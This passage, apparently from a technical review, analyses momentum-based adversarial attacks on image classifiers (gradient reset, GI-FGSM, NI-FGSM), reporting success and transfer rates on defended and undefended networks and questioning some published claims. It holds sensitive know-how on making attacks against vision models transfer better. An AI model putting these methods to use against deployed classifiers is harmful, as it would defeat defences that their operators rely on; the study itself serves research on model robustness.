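xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + μ² · gₜ + (1 + μ) · α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

The printed formula has a minus sign before the last term, which would lower the loss. The update is a rearranged form of Nesterov's method that avoids computing a gradient at a look-ahead point. Unlike MI-FGSM, it takes the sign of only the current gradient and adds the accumulated gradient in proportion to its size.

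In the formula as printed, the accumulated gradient has little effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so after normalisation by the L1 norm, the entries of each gradient average 1/3,072 of the pixel range in size, or 0.08 of a brightness level. After five iterations, gₜ can change pixel values by an average of at most 0.4 of a level if μ is no larger than 1. The current gradient changes them by 1.6 levels if μ = 1 and α = 0.8. Setting gₜ to zero should therefore matter less than the new noise and longer steps introduced at the same time, unless the program normalises differently or α becomes very small.

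Li tested the attack on 13 defended CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8. Its average success rate was 46.3 per cent, compared with 42.4 for PGD and 36.4 for I-FGSM. The gains of 9 and 27 per cent in the abstract are relative, equivalent to about 4 percentage points over PGD and 10 over I-FGSM. Almost half of the total gain over PGD comes from two networks, where the attack gained about 12 points each. On the other 11, the gain ranged from 0.6 to 6.1 points.

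On an undefended MNIST network, the success rate rose from 29.4 to 38.4 per cent at a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range. At a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The two attacks had similar running times.

Li also says the attack transfers better, but tested it only with access to the attacked network's own gradients. Li did not test the reset separately from the noise, the step schedule and the Nesterov term. The schedule alone could explain part of the gain, since Chiang and colleagues improved on PGD just by randomizing its step size.

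### Keeping the gradient and restoring the image

Momentum initialisation (GI-FGSM), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, runs trial iterations, then restores the clean image but keeps the accumulated gradient, which is the opposite of a gradient reset. At ε = 16 and α = 1.6, each of the five trial steps is as long as the whole perturbation budget, so the first one produces the FGSM image.

When the main attack begins, the sum already contains five gradients. With μ = 1, these still make up a third of the total weight at the tenth iteration. The clean image's gradient counts twice because both the trial and the main attack start from that image.

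This method directly tests one particular reset. If the attack also set the accumulated gradient to zero when it restored the clean image, the trial would have no effect and the result would be plain MI-FGSM. The difference between the two attacks is therefore the effect of keeping those five gradients. Across twelve pairs of ordinarily trained models, keeping them raised transfer by 9 to 15 percentage points. With adversarially trained targets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.9.

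Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether restoring the clean image matters. They ran a control attack with the same number of iterations, long steps first and then short ones, but without restoring the image. They built both attacks on Inception v3 and also used DI, TI and rescaled copies of the image. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target | Long steps, image not restored | Trial, then image restored |
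|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 85.8 | 93.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 84.1 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| Three adversarially trained models, average | 39.9 | 65.7 |

So the extra iterations alone do not explain the gain, at least on five of the six targets. Even a single trial iteration helped somewhat. That iteration computes a gradient only at the clean image, so it mostly gives that gradient more weight, which fits the argument that early gradients matter for transfer.

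Zhang, Yao and Wang tested the method independently on 10,000 images, with VGG-16 as the source model. They also tried filling the sum with gradients from five random points around the clean image. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Accumulated gradient at the start | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 55.6 | 57.4 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| From five trial iterations | 60.7 | 56.9 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
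| From five random neighbours | 64.4 | 64.8 | 73.3 | 78.1 |

Trial iterations helped MI-FGSM but slightly hurt NI-FGSM, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues found that they helped both. Random neighbours worked better than trial iterations with every attack. Extra gradients therefore seem to help most when they are taken at points around the clean image, and the momentum built up along a trial path is less reliable.

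### Visibility with and without a reset

No published experiment appears to isolate how a reset affects visibility. Li recorded success rates and running times, while Wang and colleagues recorded only success rates in their benchmark. Wang, Chen and colleagues printed sample images without similarity scores.

The noise calculation suggests that momentum initialisation enlarges the perturbation. A sum that already contains five gradients changes sign less often, and the root-mean-square perturbation at ε = 16 rises from 11.9 to about 13.5. Keeping more past gradients would then increase both transfer and perturbation size, as raising μ from 0 to 1 does.

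A direct test would run MI-FGSM on the same images with and without a reset, holding ε, α and T fixed, and record transfer, APD and a perceptual score. It would also run MI-FGSM without the reset at several smaller values of ε, because lowering ε is already a simple way to make the perturbation smaller at some loss of attack success.
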